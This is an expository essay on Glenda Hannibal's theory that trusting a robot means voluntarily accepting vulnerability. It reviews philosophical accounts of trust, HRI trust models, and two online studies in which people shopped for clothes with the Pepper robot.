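# Glenda Hannibal's theory of trust and vulnerability in human-robot interaction

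## Trust, reliance and the research Hannibal started from

Glenda Hannibal argues that a person can trust a robot only when the person is vulnerable to harm, and that trusting means voluntarily accepting that vulnerability. She treats trust as something that happens in a particular interaction, so a robot's nature does not settle whether anyone can trust it.

Hannibal came to the subject from philosophy. She took a BA (2012) and an MA (2015) at Aarhus University in Denmark, according to her profile page, *Glenda Hannibal*. She then took a doctorate in computer science at TU Wien in Vienna, where she was one of ten doctoral candidates in the interdisciplinary Trust Robots Doctoral College. Her dissertation, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (2022), combines a philosophical analysis of trust with two online studies of people shopping for clothes with a robot's help and a set of interviews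 with robot experts. She has since turned to trust in artificial intelligence and the explanations that AI systems give their users. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Salzburg and principal investigator of "Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence" (SUSAI), which runs from June 2026 to April 2028. She first met her team on 2 June, according to *Kick off for the Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence (SUSAI) project* (2026) by EXDIGIT, the university's digital-science programme.

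Hannibal's dissertation belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other. HRI researchers care about trust because they assume that people will more readily accept and work with robots they trust. Hannibal thought that researchers had measured trust extensively without asking carefully enough what they were measuring, so she turned to philosophers for help.

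### Trust and reliance

Philosophers mostly analyse trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do C. In one of Hannibal's examples, Peter trusts the plumber to repair the sink. Some philosophers think this depends on a simpler, two-place relation, such as the trust one has in a parent or partner without any particular task in mind. Hannibal grants that two-place trust may be more fundamental, but she works with the three-place kind. Two-place trust can remain an attitude that never shows in behaviour, whereas HRI is about what people and robots do together, and people generally build robots to do something useful.

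Reliance, however, has the same three places. A can rely on B to cook dinner without trusting B in any richer sense. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (2014) illustrated the difference with a glass vase. If you trust a friend to look after the vase and the friend carelessly breaks it, you may feel betrayed and ask for an apology. If you rely on a shelf to hold the vase and the shelf collapses, you may be upset, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed. The vase is equally broken in both cases, but the friend, unlike the shelf, could have taken more care and owed it to you to do so.

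Annette Baier had already argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from other kinds of reliance because it is reliance on a person's goodwill towards oneself. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, not betrayed. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may still buy there because they count on a new security guard to frighten poisoners off. They now rely on other people's fear instead of trusting in their goodwill.

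Anyone who depends on another's goodwill is vulnerable if that goodwill is lacking. Baier therefore described trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" or lack of goodwill. She put vulnerability first partly because people tend to notice their trust only after someone has damaged it.

For the third place of the relation, Hannibal has a task, while Baier has something that A values and leaves in B's care, such as a child, a letter or one's health. Looking after such a thing takes judgement, so B must have some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted, however kind the intention. Discretion also allows a person who does harm on purpose to pass it off as an honest mistake and keep the other's trust. A machine that only follows a fixed sequence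 of movements has no such discretion to abuse, though a robot that chooses its own way of doing a job is closer to Baier's case.

Baier thought that trust can begin without a decision, even though she used the word "accepted". An infant trusts its parents without any act of will, and adults' trust often grows without their noticing. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, a later reply to a critic, Baier (1997) repeated that she had not meant a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage, and that a person who trusts need not have possible betrayals in mind. Hannibal's own definition differs from Baier's by making the acceptance voluntary.

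Other philosophers kept the connection between trust and betrayal but revised the part about goodwill. Richard Holton (1994) objected that a confidence trickster may count on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. He proposed that trusting people means taking a "participant stance" towards them, which involves holding them responsible and being ready to feel hurt or resentful if they let us down. Karen Jones (1996) kept goodwill but added an emotional element, optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence. Hawley dropped the appeal to motives and argued that trusting people to do something means expecting them to keep a commitment to do it, whether they made the commitment openly or acquired it by taking on a role.

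None of these accounts fits robots easily. As far as anyone knows, robots have no goodwill toward anyone, and it is hard to see how they could deserve resentment or make a binding promise. Taken strictly, the accounts imply that people can rely on a robot, as they rely on a shelf, but cannot trust it. Yet designers give many robots faces, voices and manners that make them seem to act on intentions, and people respond as if they did. Hannibal wanted a concept of trust that covered those responses without assuming that robots have minds.

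### Trust as a calculation

A different tradition treats trust as a kind of bet. On this view a person who trusts has formed a belief about how likely the other party is to come through, and the trust is reasonable if the belief is. The sociologist James Coleman (1990) put the idea into a formula, which Hannibal reports. A rational person places trust when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

where p is the probability that the other party is trustworthy, L is what the person stands to lose if the trust turns out badly, and G is what the person stands to gain if it turns out well. The formula follows from comparing averages. Trusting brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so it pays when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's inequality.

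Hannibal gives an example, without numbers, of a traveller who must decide whether to follow a service robot through a busy airport. Suppose that, compared with not using the robot, following it to the right gate saves the traveller time worth 100 euros (G), and following it to the wrong one means a missed flight and a loss of 300 euros (L). L / G is then 3, so p, the probability that the robot leads to the right gate, must be above 0.75 for the traveller to gain on average. The traveller gains an average of 20 euros at p = 0.8 (80 minus 60) and loses an average of 20 euros at p = 0.7 (70 minus 90).

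Coleman recognised that people often do not know these quantities, and thought they should then look for more information before deciding. Critics of the calculating view have challenged this advice. Wanderer and Townsend (2013) describe a parent who watches the babysitter through a hidden camera. The parent gets excellent evidence, but stops trusting the babysitter by collecting it. Jones (2004) describes a mother who leaves her teenage daughter in charge of the house for a weekend although the daughter has let her down before. The mother's estimate of p may be low, but she hopes that being trusted will make her daughter more trustworthy, so p itself depends on the decision.

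These objections matter less for the airport robot. Checking a robot's record does not wrong it, and a traveller's faith in a guidance robot will not make it find the gate more often. For robots, the more important weakness is that the formula leaves out motives. p could equally be the chance that Hawley's shelf will hold. The traveller can use Coleman's rule to judge whether following the robot is a good bet, but the rule cannot distinguish trusting the robot from relying on it.

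### How robot researchers model trust

HRI took much of its thinking about trust from earlier research on automation, including two definitions that are often used. Mayer and colleagues (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The first party is willing because it expects the second to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the second. Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, called trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. Both definitions involve vulnerability, but Mayer and colleagues equate trust with the willingness to be vulnerable, while Lee and See treat vulnerability as part of the situation and trust as a belief-like attitude a person holds in it.

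Researchers have mostly modelled performance-based trust, meaning a person's expectation about how well the robot will do its task. A meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2011) provided some evidence for this choice. It found that features of the robot, including its performance, affected trust more than features of the task and surroundings did, and that features of the person mattered least. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) surveyed the existing models in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. One of them, OPTIMo, applies where a person supervises a robot and can take over the controls. It continually updates a probability estimate of how much the supervisor trusts the robot at that moment, based on how well the robot does, how often it fails and how often the supervisor steps in. Another model, trust-POMDP, uses such an estimate to choose the robot's actions, so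 that the robot can try to raise the trust of a person who relies on it too little and lower the trust of a person who relies on it too much.

Building a robot that lowers people's trust in it can make sense because the field aims for calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the robot is, rather than for as much trust as possible. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues use "misuse" for the failures that come from trusting a robot too much and "disuse" for those that come from trusting it too little. In the airport example, a traveller who puts p at 0.9 when the robot finds the gate only six times in ten will follow it and lose 60 euros on average. A traveller who puts p at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.9 will refuse and give up an average gain of 60 euros.

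Hannibal reads most of the remaining work as an attempt to strengthen trust by reducing risk and uncertainty. She uses "risk" to mean the possibility of harm and "uncertainty" to mean not knowing whether the other party can and will do what it is trusted to do. To reduce risk, engineers have worked on detecting and avoiding collisions, making robots less stressful to be near, protecting personal data and correcting biased decisions. To reduce uncertainty, they have tried to make robots more familiar. Fischer and colleagues (2018) had a robot in a healthcare setting say aloud what it was doing, which helped non-experts better understand its actions and abilities. Wagner and Robinette (2021) warned that explanations can also make people confident in a faulty robot without helping them understand it.

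In Coleman's terms, safety work reduces L and explanations improve the traveller's estimate of p. If the airline rebooked late passengers for 50 euros, the traveller would need a p of only one third to follow the robot. Both kinds of work are worth doing, but they treat the traveller's exposure only as something to reduce. The definitions of trust include vulnerability, which for Hannibal means openness to physical or emotional harm, but the research does not go on to examine it.

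Wagner and colleagues (2018) deliberately removed vulnerability from their definition of trust. They wanted a definition that they could program into a robot, so they started from the one by Mayer and colleagues and replaced vulnerability with risk, because risk is "a more precisely and computationally defined concept". They defined trust as the belief that the other party will act to lessen one's risk, in a situation where one has put one's outcomes at risk. They considered this a minor change, and for their purpose it may have been, since a robot can compute with probabilities and losses. But Mayer and colleagues had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and the new definition makes it a belief about somebody else's behaviour. It leaves out the trusting person's attitude towards being exposed, which was also central to Baier's account.

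The field has not settled on a definition since. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles from 2014 to 2024. Ten gave no definition of trust, and about as many used their own, often adapted from Lee and See. Six used Lee and See's definition unchanged. Only two explicitly adopted that of Mayer and colleagues. This appears to conflict with Hannibal's remark that most HRI studies had moved to Mayer's definition, although 34 articles from a search of two databases are a small sample of the field. Researchers also measured trust in different ways. Nine of the articles relied on questions that the researchers had made up, such as how trustworthy the robot appeared, and seven used a validated scale. De Souza and colleagues suspect that this lack of clarity explains some of the contradictory findings about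 trust in robots.

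## Hannibal's definition of trust and the arguments for it

Interpersonal trust, the trust people place in one another, involves assumptions about motives. If robots have no motives, it seems to follow that nobody can trust them in this way. Hannibal calls this line of thought the property approach, because it settles the matter by asking whether robots have the properties that trust requires. She sets it out as an argument with four premises, which run roughly as follows:

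1. A thing belongs to a certain category, C, if and only if it has some property, P.
2. Everything in C is an appropriate target of interpersonal trust.
3. No inanimate object has P.
4. Robots are inanimate objects.

The conclusion is that robots are outside C and so are not appropriate targets of interpersonal trust. The argument is valid only with the further assumption that nothing outside C is an appropriate target. Without it, robots could be outside C and still be appropriate targets, just as cats are not dogs but are still mammals. Hannibal evidently intends this assumption, since she describes C as the category of appropriate targets.

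She discusses two candidates for P. The first is having higher-level mental states, such as beliefs, intentions, emotions and desires, which robots only simulate, as far as anyone knows. The second is the capacity for moral reasoning. Engineers can program a robot to act in line with an ethical theory, but the robot does not reason out of concern for anyone. Hannibal gives the example of a hired killer. A woman may count on him to kill her boss, and he may be very reliable at it, but she could not trust him to keep her alive, because that would mean assuming that he cares about other people's lives and is committed to doing no harm.

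### Apparent agency

Hannibal agrees that robots have no inner life, as far as anyone can tell, and that philosophers' accounts of interpersonal trust do not apply directly to robots. But she thinks that treating all trust in robots as mere reliance would leave out how people respond to apparent agency, which a robot has when it seems to act on its own intentions, whether or not it has intentions.

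People project feelings onto cars and computers too, but a robot that cries out for attention behaves in a way that encourages this. Kessler and colleagues (2017) found that a trust questionnaire written for automated machinery and one written for human-like robots gave different results in a social interaction, which suggests that people were judging more than performance. However, Christoforakos and colleagues (2021) found that human-like features affected trust only indirectly, through how competent and warm the robot seemed.

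The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2011) argues that we should understand relations between people and robots by looking at how robots appear to people rather than what they are. Hannibal follows him, largely for practical reasons. Researchers can observe that people treat a robot as an agent without settling whether it is one, or even whether those people believe it is.

She also draws on Jonathan Tallant (2019), who replied to Hawley's example of the shelf that drops a vase. Tallant agrees that it would be inappropriate to trust the shelf or feel betrayed by it, but sees no reason why people could not do both anyway. "I am capable of doing the inappropriate", he writes. In the same way, a passenger could trust a self-driving car by treating it as an agent.

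Hawley's account can allow for some trust in robots. A traveller who mistakenly thinks that an airport robot has made a promise could expect it to keep that promise, and so trust it in Hawley's sense, just as a person can fear a harmless spider. The account has more difficulty with a traveller who knows that the robot has promised nothing and still feels betrayed when it goes the wrong way. Hawley could say that this traveller only relied on the robot and that the feeling does not fit the facts. Hannibal takes the feeling as a sign that the traveller did more than rely on the robot. We cannot tell from the traveller's behaviour alone which view is right.

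Atkinson and Clark (2013) raise a more practical worry. Autonomous agents do not sense or reason as people do, and they do not share human society, so the social instincts that work well between people are likely to mislead them about machines. Atkinson and Clark expect this to cause miscommunication, errors in what people delegate, and misplaced reliance. Hannibal takes the warning seriously, and it fits well with Tallant's point, since these instincts could do no damage if nobody trusted robots in the way they trust people. The property argument may therefore be right about whom people should trust without establishing whom they do trust.

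### Trust as an event

To study what people do, Hannibal proposes an event approach, in which researchers ask whether a particular interaction is an instance of interpersonal trust. The properties of the person and the robot still matter as parts of the event, but being inanimate no longer rules a robot out from the start. At the airport, a researcher would ask whether this traveller trusted this robot on the way to the gate this morning. The answer may differ between travellers even though the robot is the same. In *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hannibal and Weiss (2022) also use the approach to argue that researchers should pay attention to the vulnerabilities of robots.

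Theories of events usually include a criterion of identity, which states when E and E* are the same event. Hannibal notes that philosophers have not agreed on one, and she does not offer her own. Suppose the traveller follows the robot to security, queues for twenty minutes and then follows it again to the gate. A criterion of identity would determine whether this was one event or two, but not whether the traveller trusted the robot, which is what the event approach is meant to determine. That requires an account of what makes something an event of trust, which Hannibal provides.

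The lack of a criterion for where one event of trust ends and the next begins matters more when studying trust over time. In *The dynamic nature of trust*, Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) argue that HRI researchers should treat trust as a process that develops, breaks down and recovers, rather than as a variable to measure once. In the model they describe, people first care mostly about whether a robot is dependable, later draw on what they have learned about its abilities, and eventually expect its values or interests to match their own. If trust works like this, it is unclear whether a year with a household robot contains one long event of trust or hundreds of short ones. Hannibal acknowledges that she left the event approach undeveloped and suggests that future work could build on process philosophy, which takes change to be more fundamental than fixed things and their properties.

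### Risk, uncertainty and vulnerability

Hannibal uses *Rest Energy* (1980), a performance by the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay, to show what an event of trust involves. For about four minutes, they held each other in balance with a drawn bow, its arrow pointing at Abramović's heart, while microphones under their shirts picked up their quickening heartbeats. A wrong movement or a lapse of attention could have killed her. Abramović later called the piece "the ultimate portrait of trust".

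Hannibal finds three preconditions of trust in the performance: risk, because the arrow could harm Abramović; uncertainty, because neither artist could be sure that it would not; and vulnerability, because Abramović was exposed and no longer in control. Hannibal also calls agency, or at least apparent agency, a "sufficient criterion" of interpersonal trust. Taken literally, this would mean that apparent agency is enough for trust even without the preconditions. She presumably means that the robot needs only apparent agency, not actual agency.

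Hannibal later links the preconditions, explaining that a high sense of risk and uncertainty results in vulnerability, which in turn creates a demand for trust. Wagner and colleagues thought that they could replace risk with vulnerability or the reverse, but Hannibal distinguishes them. She says that people manage or control risk and uncertainty, whereas they can accept vulnerability. Even if an engineer had calculated the chance that the arrow would slip, Abramović herself would still have had to agree to stand in front of it.

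In *Rest Energy*, Ulay was trying not to hurt his partner, so the performance included the goodwill that Baier thought essential to trust. It illustrates the preconditions well, but it cannot show that trust is possible without goodwill.

### The guiding definition

Hannibal includes the preconditions in what she calls a guiding definition of trust. It covers cases where agent A may come to harm if agent B does not do C, and where it is uncertain whether B can and will do C. In such cases, A trusts B to do C in situation S if and only if A voluntarily agrees to accept vulnerability.

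A is any autonomous agent able to trust, and B is any autonomous agent able to perform a specific task. C is an act or a way of behaving in some domain. S is a "trust situation" located in a region of space and time, which is the part of the definition that draws on the event approach. Taken literally, the definition is circular because it uses the terms "trust situation" and "able to trust" to define trust. This is easy to fix by letting S be any situation with the right kind of risk and uncertainty, and A any agent that can accept vulnerability.

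In the airport example, A is the traveller, B is the robot, C is leading the traveller to the right gate, and S is their walk through the terminal before this flight. The traveller may miss the flight and does not know whether the robot can and will find the gate. The traveller is vulnerable because they are short of time in an unfamiliar airport, and they trust the robot by willingly accepting that vulnerability and following the robot. Someone in the same position who refused and looked for a member of staff would be vulnerable without trusting the robot.

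Hannibal argues that vulnerability must already be present for trust to be relevant. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues agree that researchers often overlook vulnerability, but they report that HRI studies often define trust as a process in which people make themselves vulnerable, which makes vulnerability a result of trusting. Both descriptions fit the traveller, who could have missed the flight before meeting the robot but became vulnerable in a new way by following it away from the departures board. Abramović was not exposed to the arrow until she took part in the performance. Hannibal's claim is therefore more convincing as a point about logic than about timing, because accepting vulnerability requires some vulnerability to accept, even if the exposure and the acceptance begin together.

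The definition also gives different results from performance-based trust. Suppose two travellers both think that the robot finds the right gate nine times in ten. One stands to lose 300 euros, while the other can take any flight that day and does not mind which. Their performance-based trust is the same, but on Hannibal's definition only the traveller with something to lose can trust the robot. The definition also allows that a traveller who puts the robot's chances at 0.6 may trust it by following it, although Coleman's rule required more than 0.75 at those stakes. However, the definition does not provide a degree of trust, which researchers need to judge whether someone trusts a robot too much. It could supplement performance-based models but not replace them.

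### Accepting vulnerability instead of removing it

Hannibal calls vulnerability relational, an idea she takes from a later book by Coeckelbergh (2013). He argues that vulnerability arises as people engage with the world, and that it is neither simply an objective fact about them, which an outsider could assess, nor only a feeling. People make themselves vulnerable by travelling, working and loving, whereas a bridge is vulnerable without doing anything.

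Relational vulnerability varies with the encounter: a pilot who needs a guide in a foreign airport does not need one at home. In another sense, everyone is always vulnerable, and Hannibal agrees with the legal scholar Martha Fineman (2008) that dependence on other people and institutions is part of human life. If vulnerability meant only this dependence, the precondition for trust would hold in every interaction and would not help to identify events of trust. Hannibal also uses the idea of relational vulnerability to criticise experiments in which vulnerability consists of a robot's remarks about its own failings, because these experiments make vulnerability a property of one party's behaviour.

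Hannibal calls vulnerability "active" because people can recognise and accept it. She relies here on Brené Brown (2012), a social work researcher who studied shame. Brown argues that people avoid vulnerability because they associate it with fear and disappointment, although love, belonging and creativity also depend on it. Hannibal infers that accepting vulnerability can strengthen people's interactions with robots. But Brown's work is about people, who can respond to openness with openness of their own, so it gives little reason to expect the same benefits from being open to a robot.

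Hannibal's argument against trying to design vulnerability away is stronger. The sociologist Barbara Misztal (2011) observed that "in the absence of vulnerability trust is not required". Hannibal concludes that trying to strengthen trust by eliminating vulnerability undermines the need for trust. Under Coleman's rule, if the traveller would lose nothing by missing the flight, it would make sense to follow the robot however small its chance of finding the gate. The traveller would have no vulnerability to accept, and so would not be trusting the robot. Complete transparency would have a similar effect. If the robot displayed its route and the traveller could check every turn against the airport's signs, no uncertainty would remain for trust to deal with.

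For any particular danger, this seems to be no loss, since the traveller wanted to reach the gate, not to trust a robot. Hannibal argues that nobody can remove vulnerability altogether, not that robots should be less safe. A person with no vulnerability would have to be completely self-sufficient, and Coeckelbergh argues that technologies that remove some vulnerabilities create others. A traveller with a free rebooking guarantee, for example, now depends on the airline to honour it.

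For safety work, this means asking which vulnerabilities will remain and whether people can accept them without serious harm. For transparency, it suggests a good explanation should help people understand what they are accepting. For example, a traveller might want to know that the robot often makes mistakes after late gate changes, even if knowing this makes them less willing to follow it.

### Testing the definition

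Hannibal describes her method as conceptual analysis, which means looking for necessary and sufficient conditions and testing them against possible cases. She presents the definition as only a first step, so it is fair to ask which cases don't fit it.

One difficulty is that the definition does not mention goodwill. Baier's shoppers, who count on a guard to frighten off poisoners, may knowingly accept the remaining danger. On Hannibal's definition they then trust the would-be poisoners not to act, whereas Baier thought they merely relied on the poisoners' fear. The definition does exclude Hawley's shelf, because B has to be an autonomous agent. But a driverless airport train arguably is one, and passengers can willingly accept the danger of riding in it without supposing that it has any motives. They would then count as trusting the train, though most philosophers would say they only rely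 on it.

Hannibal has a partial answer. In her conclusion she describes vulnerability as a precondition of trust, whether trust means reliance or interpersonal trust, so she does not expect vulnerability alone to separate the two. Interpersonal trust also involves apparent agency and social and ethical concerns, such as whether the robot will take a person's interests into account. In her conceptual analysis, she also treats benevolence, the trusted party's intention to do good to the one who trusts, as a reason for trusting. In the account of her first survey study, she and her two co-authors go further and call vulnerability and benevolence "two interrelated constitutive elements" of the way people trust robots. But the guiding definition includes only vulnerability. To separate trust from reliance, it would also need a clause requiring A to assume something about B's motives.

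The words "if and only if" cause a different problem, because they make accepting vulnerability sufficient for trust wherever there is risk and uncertainty. The definition still allows people to be vulnerable without trusting, and Hannibal points out that they may feel vulnerable without turning to trust as a way of coping. But a traveller might think the robot is hopeless and follow it out of curiosity, prepared to miss the flight. This traveller has voluntarily accepted vulnerability, yet it would be odd to say that they trust the robot to find the gate.

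The definition from Rousseau and colleagues (1998), which Hannibal quotes alongside others, avoids this result by requiring that the acceptance of vulnerability rest on "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". Adding that requirement would exclude the curious traveller, but it might also exclude the mother in Jones's example, who leaves her unreliable daughter in charge of the house without much confidence that it will go well. A weaker condition, that A hopes B will come through, would include the mother and still exclude a traveller who does not care where the robot goes.

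"Voluntarily" is the most restrictive word in the definition. It is partly justified, since people do sometimes decide to trust. Holton describes a drama class in which students let themselves fall and rely on their classmates to catch them, and he says that it feels then as though one is deciding whether to trust. But infants make no such decision, and Baier thought that they still trust their parents. In a footnote, Hannibal sets aside the debate about whether people can be forced to trust and limits her study to those who are free to choose, although she grants that the debate could be relevant to robots for children and elderly people. This is a considerable limitation, because many of the ethical worries at the start of her dissertation are about those groups.

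Care residents are a less clear case than infants. Hannibal mentions elderly people who depend on a robot to help them out of bed because their family or care home decided to use one. On her definition, these residents are vulnerable and rely on the robot, but its presence does not mean that they trust it. They could come to trust it if they were free to refuse its help and accepted that help anyway. If the only alternative is staying in bed, it is doubtful that they are really free to refuse. The restriction is useful here because it means a care home cannot count residents' dependence on a robot as evidence of their trust.

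The word also excludes adults who can choose but do not stop to think. Baier held that people often trust without noticing it, but Hannibal holds that people who trust are aware of their vulnerability and go ahead despite it. A traveller who follows the robot without considering what could go wrong has not accepted any risk, and so does not trust it on her definition. The definition therefore excludes much of what people ordinarily call trust. It also does not specify how much people must know about a risk before they can accept it.

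Hannibal's later research is close to this last question. On her profile page, *Glenda Hannibal*, she describes it as extending her work on interpersonal trust to the relation between trust and knowledge, in explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) and in recommender systems. The University of Salzburg's list of her publications includes *The Challenge of Understanding Explanations for User Trust in AI* (2026), an online experiment about job matching that she published with C. Bauer.

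## Two studies of people shopping with a robot

Hannibal defines trusting a robot as knowingly accepting vulnerability, so people who have to trust a robot should be able to notice that they are vulnerable. Hannibal and her colleagues looked for this feeling in two studies of people buying clothes with a robot's help. Hannibal, Weiss and Charisi (2021) presented the first as a proof of concept in *The robot may not notice my discomfort*. They had planned to run it in person, but because of COVID-19 they built an interactive online survey instead. The follow-up was also online.

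### How the researchers measured trust and vulnerability

Like Baier, the sociologist Guido Möllering (2006) thinks that people notice trust mainly when something goes wrong. The researchers therefore had the robot let every participant down in some small way. They did not ask about trust beforehand, because asking might have made participants wary.

After the shopping, participants rated the robot on the Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by Ullman and Malle (2018). It has 16 items, such as "skilled" and "competent". People rate each item from 0 to 7, or mark it "does not fit" if they think it makes no sense for a robot. The ratings give four scores, for how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the robot seems. The reliable and capable scores make up "capacity trust", which is close to performance-based trust. The sincere and ethical scores make up "moral trust",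 which is closer to the trust people place in one another.

Participants then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had felt vulnerable at any time, and described the experience in their own words. The researchers looked for uncomfortable feelings caused by the robot's behaviour, such as disappointment, anger or helplessness, as evidence of openness to harm.

They asked about benevolence in a similar way. Following Livnat (2004), they considered a robot benevolent if it seems to care about the person, acts on that concern and understands enough to do some good.

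### Discounts, gender settings and irrelevant questions

Participants saw photographs of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, and chose their answers to it from a list. Pepper greeted them, helped them pick an item, did something wrong and then failed to put it right. Each participant went through one of three scenarios, chosen at random:

- **Economy:** Pepper offered a discount and then left it out of the final price.
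- **Privacy:** Pepper suggested changing the gender on the customer's account because of the clothes they had chosen. Whatever they replied, it asked to use their answer as training material.
- **Transparency:** Pepper asked for irrelevant information, supposedly to recommend better clothes.

The researchers kept 98 surveys from May and June 2020: 36 for economy, 30 for privacy and 32 for transparency. Participants were 36 years old on average. The researchers recruited partly through mailing lists on human-computer interaction, and about a fifth of the participants knew robots from their work. Another 364 people started the survey but didn't finish it. If those who quit were the people Pepper annoyed most, the results are too favorable to the robot.

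The average ratings were lowest for economy and highest for privacy on every score:

| MDMT score (0–7) | Economy | Transparency | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.33 | 2.73 | 3.44 |
| Capable | 2.18 | 2.26 | 3.13 |
| Sincere | 2.61 | 3.21 | 3.78 |
| Ethical | 2.10 | 3.20 | 3.92 |
| Capacity trust | 2.24 | 2.54 | 3.20 |
| Moral trust | 2.13 | 3.13 | 3.61 |

The researchers used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. The scenario made a significant difference to how reliable (p = 0.039) and ethical (p = 0.011) Pepper seemed, and to moral trust (p = 0.035). In each case, only the difference between the economy and privacy scenarios was significant. The evidence is modest, because the researchers tested six scores and a strict (Bonferroni) correction for that many tests would require p to be below about 0.008, which none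 of the three results meets.

Hannibal and colleagues took averages below 4 as a sign that the violations had worked. But the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 7 is 3.5, and three of the privacy scores are above it. There was also no group of shoppers whom Pepper served well to compare these ratings with. Patients who exercised with a robot instructor in *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) gave it over 5.6 for performance and about 4.9 for moral trust on the MDMT. These higher scores fit the idea that Pepper's mistakes lowered its ratings, although the robot, the task and the people were all different.

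Only 61 of the 98 participants have a moral trust score, apparently because the others marked some of the words as not fitting a robot. The scores that come closest to interpersonal trust therefore leave out people who think, as the property approach implies, that a robot cannot be sincere or ethical.

Participants who said they had felt vulnerable tended to trust Pepper less, and rated it as significantly less reliable (p = 0.02) and less ethical (p = 0.047). Doubts about its benevolence mattered more, as people who thought Pepper had not acted in their interest rated it significantly lower on all six scores. In the economy scenario, 28 of the 36 participants thought this. Felt vulnerability, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

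The answers to the two yes/no questions had a weak positive correlation (r = 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). The benevolence question asked whether Pepper was *not* acting in the person's interest, so the correlation presumably means that people who felt vulnerable were more likely to doubt its benevolence. The researchers admit that the negative wording may have confused some participants. Older participants were also slightly more likely to say they had felt vulnerable (r = 0.28), and they tended to rate Pepper as slightly less capable (r = −0.23) and less ethical (r = −0.36). None of these links with age reappeared in the follow-up.

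The researchers sorted 367 passages from the written answers by theme. Of these, 44% were about the interaction itself, 25% about Pepper's unclear reasons and 14% about feelings, while privacy and money together made up only 16%. Many people connected vulnerability with a loss of control. One said the limited choice of answers "made ME the machine in this interaction". Another thought Pepper was "obviously acting for the store, not me". The paper's title comes from a participant who found vulnerability less unpleasant with a robot, because "the robot may not notice my discomfort as a friend would".

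### The follow-up on privacy

In *Tolerating Untrustworthy Robots* (2022), Hannibal, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss returned to the privacy scenario, which they expected to matter more as robots enter everyday life. They replaced the photographs with videos of Pepper in front of a picture of a clothes shop. They collected 32 complete surveys between March and July 2021 and interviewed 11 participants about a week after the survey.

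They also changed the questions. Some people in the first study had struggled to see what "vulnerable" had to do with buying clothes, so the researchers added an explanation in brackets: "feeling uncomfortable or experienced any negative emotions". In the original privacy scenario, 8 of 30 participants said they felt vulnerable. In the second study, 17 of 32 did. The videos may have contributed, but it was also much easier to answer yes to the new question. A shopper who is merely irritated has experienced a negative emotion without being exposed to harm in any meaningful sense. One participant made this distinction explicitly: "I did not have a feeling of vulnerability but I felt uncomfortably".

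With the new wording, the link between vulnerability and low trust became stronger:

| MDMT score (0–7) | Felt vulnerable | Did not feel vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.58 | 4.46 |
| Capable | 1.87 | 3.54 |
| Sincere | 2.36 | 3.72 |
| Ethical | 2.72 | 5.21 |
| Capacity trust | 2.34 | 4.13 |
| Moral trust | 2.27 | 4.88 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for sincerity. But the groups were tiny. Because some participants answered "does not fit", the moral trust averages come from seven people who felt vulnerable and five who did not.

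Benevolence showed the opposite change. The researchers now asked whether Pepper had acted against the participant's benefit, and 23 of 32 said yes. Those who said yes again gave lower ratings, but none of the differences was significant. With as few as two people in one of the groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Feeling vulnerable also did not correlate significantly with thinking that Pepper had acted against one's benefit.

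In the interviews, many participants did not seem to see their relation to Pepper as interpersonal. One said that the criterion for a machine was "not so much trust, but maybe reliability", and another held the robot's builders responsible for what it did. Several thought that little could go wrong when shopping for clothes, and one said that medicine might be different. Others took the encounter personally. One interviewee felt that Pepper had pushed into an intimate sphere by commenting on gender, and would have been offended if this had happened in a real shop.

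The researchers found no relevant difference between the vulnerabilities people reported straight after the survey and those they mentioned after a week's reflection. They had expected the answers to differ.

### Going back to a robot that let them down

Of the 17 people who had felt vulnerable, seven said that they would use Pepper again in the same situation, even if the same thing might happen. So did seven of the 23 who thought that it had acted against their benefit. Some hoped that it would be useful or would improve, while others were curious or wanted to play with it. The researchers give no matching figure for people who had not felt vulnerable, so it is unclear how much feeling vulnerable discouraged people from using Pepper again.

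Hannibal and colleagues connect this with the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it and will give up personal information for a small reward. Earlier results on robots were mixed. Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux found in a survey that people's privacy concerns had no effect on whether they intended to use robots. When they described concrete situations to people instead, the paradox disappeared.

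The abstract of *Tolerating Untrustworthy Robots* presents the findings as showing that the privacy paradox extends to trust in robots. That claim is stronger than the data support. A privacy paradox is a gap between what people say and what they do, but this study recorded only what people said, both about their feelings and about a possible second visit. Participants also complained about being pushed to buy something, which is not a privacy concern. Someone who dislikes a mild breach but thinks a useful robot would be worth it is making a trade-off, which need not be paradoxical.

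The abstract also states that participants considered only usefulness and entertainment, not the breach, when deciding whether to visit again. The written answers are more varied. One person would return only if Pepper improved quickly "and without harming me", and another said that, because of the risk, they would return "only out of curiosity".

People who felt vulnerable and would go back come closest to meeting Hannibal's definition of trust, because they would be choosing to accept vulnerability. Yet she and her colleagues describe them as tolerating an untrustworthy robot, which seems right. The participant who would return only out of curiosity resembles the curious traveller in the airport example, who fits the definition without trusting the robot.

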